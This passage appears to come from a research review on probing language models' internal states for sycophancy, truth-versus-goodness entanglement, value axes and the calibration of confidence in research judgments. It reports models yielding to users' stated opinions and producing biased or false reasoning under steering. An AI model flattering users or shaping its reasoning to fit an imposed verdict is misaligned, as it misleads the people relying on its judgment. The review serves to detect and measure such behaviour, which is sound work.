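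Models may handle opinion questions differently from factual ones, and the difference varies by model. Baez and colleagues compared conversations in which a model accepts a false claim under pressure with conversations in which it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's opinion. Probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.70 and 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the steering directions for the two kinds were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.11. Chen and colleagues found their clearest results in this same model, so the heads they identified may not carry opinions about research.

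Baez and colleagues' labels also don't involve the model's own opinion. Another model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the neutral reply at the start of each conversation, so the tested model abandoned a position that had never been its own. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses a more suitable definition, which counts an answer as sycophantic only if the user's stated belief changed it, so agreement the model would have given anyway doesn't count. This requires asking each question with and without the stated belief.

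### Varying the author, the audience and the consensus

That comparison still mixes two effects, because an opinion can be useful evidence as well as social pressure. *BASIL* (2025) separates them by adding a prompt in which an unspecified third party holds the belief. It measures changes in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a model gives a forecast a probability of 0.50 with no stated belief, 0.60 when a third party predicts the outcome, and 0.80 when the user does. The log odds go from 0 to 0.41 to 1.39. The increase of 0.41 might be a reasonable response to evidence. The further increase of 0.98 is harder to justify unless the user knows more than the third party.

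A logistic probe's w·h + b is already a log odds, so researchers could analyse its scores in the same way. They could extend the method to all the stated opinions by writing eight versions of a prompt about the same proposal, covering every combination of what the author thinks, what most researchers think and what the user hopes to hear. Here are invented scores for one proposal:

| Author | Majority of the field | Score if the user hopes for "promising" | Score if the user hopes for "unpromising" |
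|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | Promising | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Promising | Unpromising | 1.2 | −1.8 |
| Unpromising | Promising | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Unpromising | Unpromising | 0.8 | −2.2 |

Changing only the user's hopes moves the score by 3.0, compared with 2.0 for the majority view and 0.4 for the author's view. This probe mostly measures the expected answer. The stated opinions cancel out across all eight prompts, so the average score of 0.5 is the best estimate of how the probe scores the proposal itself.

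That average could still reflect debate's reputation in the training data, which no prompt can reverse, so made-up approaches would again be useful. Researchers could also add a failed pilot study to all eight prompts, which should lower the average if the average reflects an assessment of the evidence. To check whether the majority's effect is a response to evidence, they could say that the survey's respondents hadn't read the proposal. An evaluator should then give the survey little weight, but a probe for the majority view might score the prompt as before.

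Researchers could use the same prompts to train a better probe. They would ask the model about many proposals without mentioning anyone's opinion and use its answers as labels. They would then train the probe on hidden states from the eight versions of each proposal. All eight get the same label, so the stated opinions can't help predict it. The precautions about related drafts and wording-only classifiers apply here too.

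The choice of layer may matter too. Kozlowski and colleagues found that representations consistent with a political persona formed only after about half of a model's layers. An earlier layer might therefore be less affected by the character the model is playing, but it might also come before any verdict on the proposal has formed.

If the probe fails at every layer, the verdict may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Or a model given three other opinions may never form its own. In that case, researchers would have to look for the model's opinion in prompts that don't mention anyone else's.

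## Truth and goodness on a shared internal direction

A probe could give "debate is promising" a high score because the model treats the claim as true, or because the claim is good news. Some of the earlier results suggest that models don't fully separate truth from goodness. The direction that Gilg and colleagues found for preferred tasks also separates true statements from false ones, and the attention heads that Liga and colleagues studied contribute to judgments by several standards. If a truth direction partly tracks general approval, its score on an evaluative claim could come entirely from approval.

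People's ratings of words on scales such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard also overlap. Three dimensions account for most of the variation, and one of them is good–bad. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found a similar structure in two Llama models. They built a direction for each of 32 scales from ten pairs of opposites. If the directions had been unrelated, the three main dimensions would have accounted for about 9% of the variation among them, but they accounted for over 45% in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger one. Steering along one scale also shifted words on other scales, in proportion to the cosine similarity of the directions, so pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" is likely to make the model call it softer too. The study used single words, which aren't true or false, so it can't show whether truth overlaps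 with goodness for whole claims.

The hidden states that truth probes read probably contain information about tone. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a single direction in small models that separates positive from negative text. Removing it from the hidden states reduced a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%. Much of the information about tone was therefore at punctuation marks, and truth probes usually read the hidden state at the full stop.

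### An axis built from value judgments

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) give the most direct evidence for a shared direction. They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." To define their direction, they used 134 statements, chosen so that the model supported about half, and saved the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer. They then found the direction along which these hidden states varied most, using principal component analysis, which needs no labels.

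Lu and colleagues call this direction the judgment axis. In layer 28 of 48, it accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and a statement's score along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's choice.

They repeated the procedure with 100 claims about the alphabet, such as "'a' comes before 'b'", which the model had to call right or wrong. This gave a second direction, for simple facts. When they scored the alphabet claims along both directions, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.995. They concluded that the model represents "what is good" and "what is true" on a shared dimension.

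The directions are less alike, with a similarity of 0.640. Two such directions can still rank the same claims almost identically if the data vary mostly in one way, as with the truth probes that Ying and colleagues compared. Research judgments vary in many more ways, so the directions could rank them differently.

The alphabet axis may also track the model's answers rather than the facts. In seven of the eight models Lu and colleagues tested, the scores predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones. For Gemma-2-9B, which got only 51% of the claims right, the AUROC was 1.000 for its own answers and 0.706 for the correct ones. The two tasks could therefore share a signal of assent, since the model is about to endorse or reject something in both.

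Steering suggests that assent isn't the whole explanation. Pushing the hidden states along the judgment axis made the model rate news headlines as more positive in tone, which doesn't require agreeing with them. When the model had to choose between two words after a meaningless string of letters, the push moved it towards the more positive word but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". However, some of the positive words, such as "correct", also express assent.

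### When the reasoning follows the verdict

Lu and colleagues then steered the model while it reasoned in writing. In one task, the model was told to compare the letters of two words step by step before answering whether one comes before the other in the alphabet. When they steered it towards accepting that "ice" comes before "house", it wrote that "i" comes before "h". The conclusion followed from the reasoning, but only because of this false step. The harder they steered against the correct answer, the more often the model made such errors.

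On general knowledge questions, the push also changed which evidence the model chose. In one example about toads and frogs, the model emphasised their differences when pushed towards "no" and their shared classification when pushed towards "yes". A research proposal usually has real considerations on both sides, so a reader would find selective evidence harder to notice than a mistake about the alphabet.

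The model could also argue for an imposed position on open-ended topics, such as whether aliens have visited Earth. Another model judged whether its arguments were sound, meaning factually correct and consistent with the conclusion. It rated 66.7% of them sound under the strongest push towards opposing the claims, and 36.7% under the strongest push towards supporting them.

These experiments show that pushing a model along the axis can sway its reasoning, but not that its reasoning ordinarily works this way, because the researchers imposed the verdict from outside. Still, a model's favorable written review of a proposal may not independently confirm a probe's high score, because the same approval could have produced both.

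### An axis for being on the right track

Approval of a proposal also differs from a model's estimate of how well its own work is going. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looks for such an estimate. It uses "value" as in reinforcement learning, to mean how likely the current course of action is to achieve the goal.

The researchers built their axis from a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 of these games, playing the guesser, so they could control when the player discovered the rule. They ran the games through Qwen3-8B and took the first paragraph after the discovery. The axis is the average hidden state of the tokens after the paragraph satisfied the rule, minus the average for the tokens before. On games with new rules, the axis separated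 the two groups of tokens with an AUROC above 0.95.

When Qwen3-8B solved competition mathematics problems, steering it towards high value made it say more often that its answer was probably correct. It also made the model say "yes" less often when asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't just promote the word "yes". High-value steering reduced backtracking, in which the model writes something like "Wait" and changes its approach, while low-value steering increased it. Without steering, the score dropped sharply just before the model backtracked.

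Training a model to have a preference changed its scores on this axis. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model to pick a particular word from a short list, using a method that rewards one reply over another. That word had the highest value score in 21% of trials before training, which is close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The rate at which the models picked the word rose much more, from 27% to 88%, so the axis captured only part of the new preference.

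The preference also affected unrelated work. When a model had to use its preferred word in variable names, it wrote code with fewer comments, as it did under high-value steering. Control words did not have this effect. Similarly, if training rewarded a model for praising debate, writing about debate might raise its value score even without new evidence that debate works.

Jiang and colleagues also found a separate direction, the "boundary" axis, that fits general approval better. They built it by comparing the paragraph after the first +1 with the paragraph that earned it. In ten of the trained models, they measured how often each axis ranked the preferred word highest, both in the user's message and in the model's reply. On the value axis, the rate rose from 24.1% to 35.9% in the reply but barely changed in the user's message (19.3% to 20.2%). On the boundary axis, it rose in both places.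 Steering an option in the user's message along the boundary axis also made the untrained model choose it more often, but steering it along the value axis did not.

What a probe measures may therefore depend on which part of the conversation it reads. A high score might reflect approval of the proposal when the probe reads the user's message, but confidence that the review is going well when it reads the model's own review. Most of these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

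Related work suggests that training uses existing directions of this kind rather than creating new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, researchers trained models in a maze of emotionally neutral symbols and extracted directions for rewarded and punished moves. Steering with the punishment direction made models report negative states, refuse requests, backtrack and express uncertainty, even if they had not been trained in the maze. The researchers interpret the axis as an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals.

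The name researchers give an internal direction can imply more than their experiments establish. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues that current experiments don't adequately separate states that function like pleasure and displeasure from preferences, value judgments and role-play. Experiments on a direction called "truth" also need to separate truth from related properties.

### Moral content in ratings of grammar and price

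In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models can judge a sentence's grammar separately from the morality of the act it describes, as people can. They wrote four versions of each of 17 actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. A second set mentioned an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist during the kidney donation. Moral value was therefore nearly unrelated to grammar in the first set and to price in the second. People's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at only 0.05.

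Many models mixed them up. For example, Qwen2.5-7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, while people rated it 8.22. The table shows correlations for five of the models.

| Model | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with real prices |
|---|---|---|---|
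| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |

In the last three models, morality had almost no effect on grammar ratings but still affected price ratings. Qwen2.5-7B's price ratings followed the morality of the action much more closely than the price of the object. Neither grammar nor price, however, had much effect on moral ratings.

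Cho and colleagues also tested whether moral information inside the model was causing the errors. They calculated a moral direction from descriptions of good and bad actions, then reversed each hidden state's component along it while the model rated prices. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between rated and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings improved too, while ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, didn't change. Removing the component instead of reversing it hadn't worked reliably, and Cho and colleagues don't know why.

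In Qwen2.5-7B, sentences that scored higher on the moral direction also tended to score higher on the price direction in an early layer (correlation 0.37), but lower in a middle layer (correlation −0.80). These results don't fit a simple picture of one goodness direction throughout the model. The effect of moral content on a probe could therefore reverse from one layer to another.

A proposal's purpose could affect research ratings in the same way. Suppose two proposals have identical methods, but one aims to prevent AI accidents and the other to improve advertising. A model that mixes kinds of value might rate the first proposal's statistics as more rigorous. Researchers could check for this by swapping the purposes and leaving the methods unchanged.

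### How a perfect truth probe can read goodness

A probe could have the same problem and still classify every factual statement correctly. Suppose its score is:

score = 2 × truth + 1 × goodness

Truth is +1 for a true claim, −1 for a false one, and 0 for one with no truth value. Goodness is +1 for welcome news and −1 for unwelcome news. The last column is the sigmoid of the score.

| Kind of claim | Truth | Goodness | Score | Probability |
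|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and welcome | +1 | +1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| True and unwelcome | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| False and welcome | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| False and unwelcome | −1 | −1 | −3 | 0.05 |
| No truth value, welcome | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| No truth value, unwelcome | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.27 |

With a threshold at zero, the probe classifies all four kinds of factual statement correctly, and its AUROC is 1. For a claim with no truth value, the sign of the score depends only on goodness. If "debate is promising" is such a claim and is welcome, the probe classifies it as true. Its score exactly equals that of an unwelcome truth, so no threshold can separate the two.

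The same result holds for other weights. If the score is a × truth + b × goodness, with both weights positive, the probe classifies every factual claim correctly whenever a is greater than b. For claims with no truth value, goodness alone determines the sign of the score, however small b is. A small b keeps those scores near zero, where a probe that can abstain might abstain.

This mixture can arise from ordinary training. Let t and g be unit vectors for the truth and goodness directions in the hidden states, with a cosine similarity of 0.5. A statement's hidden state is truth × t + goodness × g. A probe with w = 2t then gives 2 × truth + 2 × 0.5 × goodness, which is the score above. Logistic regression can tilt w to cancel an overlapping feature, but only if that feature varies in the training data. Statements about cities are seldom good or bad news, so training on them doesn't teach the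 probe to cancel goodness.

Training the probe on all four kinds of factual statement (true or false, about good or bad things) would teach it to ignore goodness. If the truth direction t is (1, 0) and the goodness direction g is (0.5, 0.87), then w = (2, −1.15) scores truth as before and goodness at about 0. But this probe would return 0.5 for every claim with no truth value. If the old probe's score for "debate is promising" reflected only approval, the corrected probe would return 0.5 for that claim too.

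The mixture can be detected from how the probe ranks factual statements, but not from its accuracy on them. The mixed probe separates welcome from unwelcome statements with an AUROC of 0.75, even though the two are equally likely to be true. Among true statements alone, the AUROC is 1. A probe that tracked only truth would score 0.5 in both cases.

### Correctness as one kind of goodness

A shared direction has a less worrying explanation. A correct answer is a good answer, and English uses "right" and "wrong" for both sums and conduct. Cho and colleagues suspect that the many uses of "good" in training text lead models to represent different kinds of good things in similar ways. If correctness is a kind of goodness, we should expect truth and value to share a direction, and the overlap that Lu and colleagues found isn't evidence of a fault.

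On this view, the shared direction might represent "good by the standard that applies here". For a claim about the alphabet, the standard is correctness. For a research proposal such as debate, it might be scientific promise. The score would then be useful to someone who wants to know how the model rates the proposal, even though the model uses the same direction for correctness.

But a shared direction is harmless only if the model doesn't mix one kind of goodness with another. A true report that an experiment failed is a good report, even though the news is bad. If the direction represents correctness when the model checks a report, the bad news shouldn't lower the score. GPT-5.4 Nano's grammar ratings show that a model can keep two standards apart in its answers, but its price ratings show that the same model can fail to do so for another pair. Whether a shared direction is harmless therefore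 has to be tested for each model and each pair of standards, and the relevant pair here is truth and welcomeness.

### Crossing truth with welcomeness

The test needs unwelcome truths and welcome falsehoods. For example, researchers could write a prompt saying that a method had to keep its error rate below 5% on a held-out test, which uses data kept back during development. Half the prompts would report an error rate of 4% and the other half 9%. Each would end with the statement that the method passed or the statement that it failed, and the probe would read the hidden state at the final full stop. Here are invented scores for one probe:

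| Result in the prompt | Statement | True? | Welcome? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% errors | "The method passed its held-out test" | Yes | Yes | 3.3 |
| 9% errors | "The method failed its held-out test" | Yes | No | 0.7 |
| 9% errors | "The method passed its held-out test" | No | Yes | −1.3 |
| 4% errors | "The method failed its held-out test" | No | No | −2.7 |

Each effect is half the difference between two averages. True statements average 2.0 and false ones −2.0, so the effect of truth is 2.0. Welcome statements average 1.0 and unwelcome ones −1.0, so the effect of welcomeness is 1.0. Prompts that report a pass average 0.3 and those that report a failure average −0.3, so the news in the prompt has an effect of 0.3, regardless of the final statement.

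If the probe responds to correctness but no other kind of goodness, the effect of welcomeness should be close to 0. An effect of 1.0 would mean that the probe also responds to approval, even though it classifies all four statements correctly. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) separates two effects in a similar way, to test whether training had given models a specific belief or only shifted the general positivity or negativity of their replies. The estimated effect was 0.36 for the trained belief and 0.18 for positivity or negativity, so both contributed.

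A probe that responds to "failed" could be responding to the negative word or to the bad news. To separate the two, the test statements should include good news in negative words, such as "The attack on the safeguards failed", and bad news in positive words, such as "The attack succeeded". Researchers should also test several layers. Negation reversed the early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues tested, so an early-layer probe might seem to respond to bad news when it is responding to negative wording.

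Whether news is welcome also depends on the person. A method's failure disappoints its inventor and may please a competitor. Williams describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic built directions for 171 emotions from short stories. The main dimension of these directions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how positive each emotion is. The model used the same representations for the assistant, the user and fictional characters, so a probe could be detecting the feelings of someone in the prompt. Researchers could check this with two prompts that give the same test result, one in which the user invented the method and one in which the user invented a competing method.

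Researchers would then need to repeat the test with evaluative claims, because a probe that ignores welcomeness for factual claims might not ignore it for evaluative ones. They could use made-up approaches with stated odds and weights, so that the prompt determines whether each approach is promising. Half the approaches would have a welcome purpose, such as catching errors in AI systems, and half an unwelcome one, such as getting past a system's safeguards. Within each half, the evidence would favour some approaches and count against others.

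A method for bypassing safeguards can be promising by its inventor's standard even though most people would hope it fails. If a probe scores it lower than an error-catching method with the same odds and weights, the method's purpose is affecting the score. A high score for "debate is promising" might then reflect little more than the appeal of better oversight.

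## Confidence in a judgment that no single outcome settles

To train or test a confidence probe, researchers need a record of which answers were right. Trivia questions come with an answer key, but a verdict such as "debate is promising" does not, so researchers have to choose a substitute. A probe that is well calibrated against one substitute can be badly calibrated against another.

### Substitutes for an answer key

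| What counts as being right | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| A registered result, where an experiment passes a threshold set in advance | Whether a specific forecast came true | Whether the result mattered, and how close a failure came |
| Later adoption or citation | What other researchers chose to build on | Good ideas that nobody took up, and the effect of fashion |
| A panel's majority | What informed people mostly think now | The size of the minority, and mistakes the panel shares |
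| One expert's verdict | One person's priorities | Everyone else's priorities |
| The model's own verdict after more thought | Whether a quick answer survives reflection | Any check from outside the model |

Citations are easy to collect. *TastyBench* measures research taste by how well a model predicts the rate at which papers gain citations, but warns that this is probably a flawed proxy. *IdeaTaste* (2026) uses adoption instead. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025, and the benchmark scores how closely these match what the same research communities published in 2026. The models chose similar tasks and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches.

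In blinded expert review, the proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper received the worst ratings. This is some evidence that the research community tends to adopt better ideas, and that the unmatched proposals were bad ideas rather than missed opportunities. However, the experts may share the community's tastes.

Reasoning for longer doesn't reliably bring a model's verdict closer to that of experts. When Baig and colleagues gave Fable 5 more time to reason, its agreement with researchers rose from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved on both versions of their test. *APRES* (2026) found that review committees of language models can be much more consistent than human committees. But two runs of one model share the same biases, so they can agree on a paper and both be wrong.

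### Ten claims and two panels

Suppose a probe gives each of ten claims about research a score of 0.7. Panel A endorses seven of the claims and panel B endorses four. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the probe's score and the outcome (1 for endorsed, 0 for not), so lower is better.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims endorsed | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
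| Probe's score minus share endorsed | 0 | 0.3 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The same scores are perfectly calibrated for panel A and overconfident for panel B. A reliable test would need more claims, because a panel that endorses 70% of such claims in the long run would still endorse four or fewer out of ten about 5% of the time. If panel B endorsed 40 out of 100, chance could no longer plausibly explain the result.

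Lowering every score to 0.4 would make the probe calibrated for panel B. Whether a probe can also rank claims for panel B depends on which four claims panel B endorsed. Suppose a better probe gives the seven claims panel A endorsed one score and the other three a lower score. If panel B's four are all among those seven, panel B may just be stricter, and the probe's AUROC for panel B is 0.75. If panel B endorsed the three claims panel A rejected and only one of the seven, the AUROC is 0.125, and no adjustment that keeps the claims in the same order can raise it.

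### How much reviewers agree

Real panels differ substantially. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent some submissions to two independent committees. Huang (2026) reports in *The Review Lottery* that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%) in 2014 and 203 of 882 (23.0%) in 2021. Two committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 rates would have disagreed on about 35%. In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A probe that perfectly predicted one 2021 committee's decisions would therefore have mispredicted 23% of the other's.

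*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) studies first-round reviews at another large conference. It estimates that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying assessments of a paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. When the 2027 conference was simulated twice with different reviewers, only 47% of the accepted papers were accepted again, compared with 32% if acceptance were random. Huang found no robust trend in the instability of ICLR's decisions up to 2025. However, Huang used ratings from after discussion, and those show no clear trend in Arbuzov and colleagues' data either. Arbuzov and colleagues define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers' assessments have in common, so their model can't detect a mistake that most reviewers share.

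Discussion makes panel members agree more about a proposal, but not necessarily because their judgments become more accurate. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated how reviewers changed their scores during discussion, without adding new information about the papers. For 2025, the correlation between two reviews of a paper rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Real discussions can add information, but at NeurIPS in 2021 the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after, so discussion within each committee hardly brought the two closer together.

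Baig and colleagues found that discussion improved agreement on judgments made with strong confidence, but not overall. For confident judgments, researchers' preferences between safety proposals matched those of researchers outside the discussion 59% of the time before discussion and 68% after. Across all judgments, the figure fell from 53% to 49%. Discussion may have helped researchers recognise which of their judgments others would share, although the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgments and kept only pairs with a large difference in score, so a confidence probe trained on those pairs would see few of the disputed cases where a confidence estimate is most needed.

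### Ratings before and after the work

Experts' judgment of an idea can also change once someone has carried it out. An earlier study had found that experts rated research ideas from a language model more highly than ideas from other experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether this advantage would last. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out; 24 of the ideas came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote short papers, which reviewers scored without knowing where the ideas came from.

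| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas lost their advantage and scored below the human ideas. With 43 projects, that final difference was not statistically significant, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. An idea's scores before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative.

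Ordinary disagreement between reviewers would explain some of the weak correlation, but it should have affected both kinds of idea equally. The first reviewers seem to have overrated some aspect of the AI ideas, which became clear only after the experiments. A probe trained on their ratings would have learned the same mistake. Labels from finished projects avoid this, but each one takes about 100 hours, so collecting many of them is impractical.

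### Forecasts for 415 small experiments

In *rTaste* (October 2026), Kanke obtained far more outcomes by using experiments that take less than an hour to run. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five follow-up experiments per paper. They did this once as a single researcher and once as a team, in which several instances of the model drafted, criticised and merged proposals. One of the 84 runs produced nothing, which left 415 experiments. Each went through the same steps:

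1. The agent states a hypothesis and registers an event, such as a difference in accuracy greater than 5 percentage points.
2. It gives the probability that the event will occur, and ranks its five experiments by how worth pursuing they are.
3. A separate model runs every experiment, including those ranked last.
4. Three models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) act as auditors, without knowing who proposed the experiment. They judge whether it was carried out faithfully and validly, rate its research value from 0 to 3, and rank the five.

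The auditors and two more novelty judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. In a later review, models judged that only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. Teams produced more sound, valuable and new experiments than single researchers (2.67 out of five versus 2.00), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192. Using the event rate from the other six papers as the forecast for every experiment would have scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts were informative. However, a fresh instance of the same model that had seen only the paper and the registered plans did about as well. The agents' score was better by 0.006, with a 95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse. Averaging the forecasts of all six models gave a score of 0.179.

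The rankings were less informative. The agent's top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written first did almost as well. The top-ranked experiment beat it by only 3 percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15), and in 47% of runs they were the same experiment. The top-ranked experiment was also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

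The agents may have ranked experiments partly by how likely they thought the registered outcome was. That outcome occurred for 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices. A probe that predicted an agent's ranking could therefore be detecting the agent's forecast, or just the order in which the agent wrote its ideas.

Even a registered result depends on where the agent sets the threshold. For one paper, four runs tested whether a language model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. All three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. The registered event occurred in the three runs that set the threshold at 5 percentage points, but not in the fourth, which set it at 8. A forecast of 0.7 would have had a Brier score of 0.09 in each of the first three runs and 0.49 in the fourth, although the evidence was similar.

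This wasn't an isolated case. When the event did not occur in a sound experiment, the reviewers still found the evidence informative half the time, mostly because it counted against the hypothesis. When the event did occur in a sound experiment, they found the evidence inconclusive 20% of the time. Models also set thresholds differently. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the edge of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, and their events occurred in 25% of sound experiments, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing models by how often their events occur would therefore penalise those that set stricter tests.

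Models made every judgment of value in the study, with no human baseline, and the auditors had seen the results. Pairs of auditors agreed moderately about research value, with a kappa of 0.56 to 0.69 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but the two novelty judges reached only 0.27. The evidence on forecasts is stronger than the evidence on rankings because rerunning the experiment showed whether each predicted event occurred.

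### Models trained on scientific taste

Another approach is to train a model to predict what researchers like. Some systems learn from the whole field, for example from citations. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a separate judge for each evaluator. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 research ideas, and each of five copies of the same model learned to predict a different evaluator's ratings. The table shows how often four of these judges ranked two new ideas in the same order as each evaluator.

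| Evaluator | Judge trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Trained on Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% | 60.5% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.7% | 60.0% | 91.7% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.1% | 60.3% | 91.3% | 91.9% |

The two people's ratings were nearly interchangeable as training data, and so were the two models'. But a judge trained on Haiku's ratings predicted the people's preferences about as well as guessing. A panel of models that agree with each other could therefore be a poor substitute for a panel of researchers. With only two people, the study can't show how much researchers in general agree.

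Gu and colleagues then used the judges' scores as rewards for training an idea generator. One of the two researchers preferred its ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons and the other in 17 of 30, which isn't clearly better than chance. Predicting a person's taste in existing ideas seems easier than producing ideas that suit it.

### Confidence, approval and expected agreement

A confidence probe for research judgments could use any of these labels with the same formula. With registered events as labels, its score estimates the chance that a forecast will come true. With the share of a panel that endorses each claim, it estimates expected agreement. If the labels are the model's own ratings, it measures strength of approval and isn't a confidence probe at all. These invented proposals show how far the three can diverge:

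| Proposal | Chance of the predicted result | Approval (1 to 5) | Share of experts who would give the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a published debate experiment on a new model | 0.95 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Test debaters far more capable than the judge | 0.15 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Test whether coloured text helps the judge | 0.50 | 1 | 0.95 |

The first proposal is likely to work but not very interesting. The second is likely to fail, but the evaluator thinks it is well worth trying, and experts are split. A score of 0.95 could refer to either the forecast for the first proposal or the near-unanimous rejection of the third.

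Results from *TASTE* suggest that models also have separate information about approval and agreement. Baig and colleagues asked five models which of two proposals was more important. The answers correlated strongly with the models' own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). The models' answers about which proposal was more novel correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences and at −0.22 to 0.12 with the models' own. The models could tell which proposals were more novel but gave novelty little weight in their verdicts. A probe for novelty might therefore predict the researchers' choice better than a probe for the model's approval.

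Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained models to express expected agreement directly. Their tasks were judging whether texts were sarcastic, positive or offensive. The model gives a label and a confidence, and its reward depends on how close these come to the split among human annotators:

reward = 1 − ½ (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂|)

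Here m₁ and m₂ are the model's probabilities for the two labels, and h₁ and h₂ are the shares of annotators who chose them. If seven of ten experts call an approach promising, a model that answers "promising" with a confidence of 0.9 scores 1 − ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.8, while a confidence of 0.7 scores 1. For an evenly split panel, the best confidence is as close to 0.5 as possible, even if the model is certain that the panel is split. On a forecast, 0.5 would instead mean that the model didn't know what would happen.

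Lu, Ji and colleagues measure agreement by the share of annotators who chose the more popular label, which overstates agreement when panels are small. Most of their texts had between three and six annotators. If researchers in general are evenly divided on a claim and five of them vote, at least three must agree, so the measured agreement can't fall below 0.6 and averages 0.69. A probe trained on panels of five would learn to predict moderate agreement on claims that divide the field evenly.

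### Splitting the judgment into forecasts and weights

Researchers could collect forecasts about specific outcomes and ask each evaluator how much those outcomes are worth, instead of labelling "debate is promising". The earlier calculation for researchers A and B combined the two. A confidence probe for the forecasts would have proper labels, and a funder with different priorities could reuse the probe's estimates with new weights.

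This would also help people find out what they disagree about. Baig and colleagues had a model sort 129 disagreements between researchers by their main cause. In 23%, the researchers had different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. Another 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal, and 9% from not knowing about earlier work. Evidence or more careful reading could in principle settle about half of the disagreements, but not those about how to weight the criteria.

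Using several thresholds would reduce the problem that *rTaste* exposed. Researchers could ask for the probability that debate lowers judges' error rate by at least 1, 5 and 8 percentage points. Suppose the forecasts are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the true reduction is 6 points. Only the first two events occur, so researchers would record a moderate improvement instead of just a success or failure. They would then give a 6-point reduction an explicit weight, a judgment that a single threshold would have hidden.

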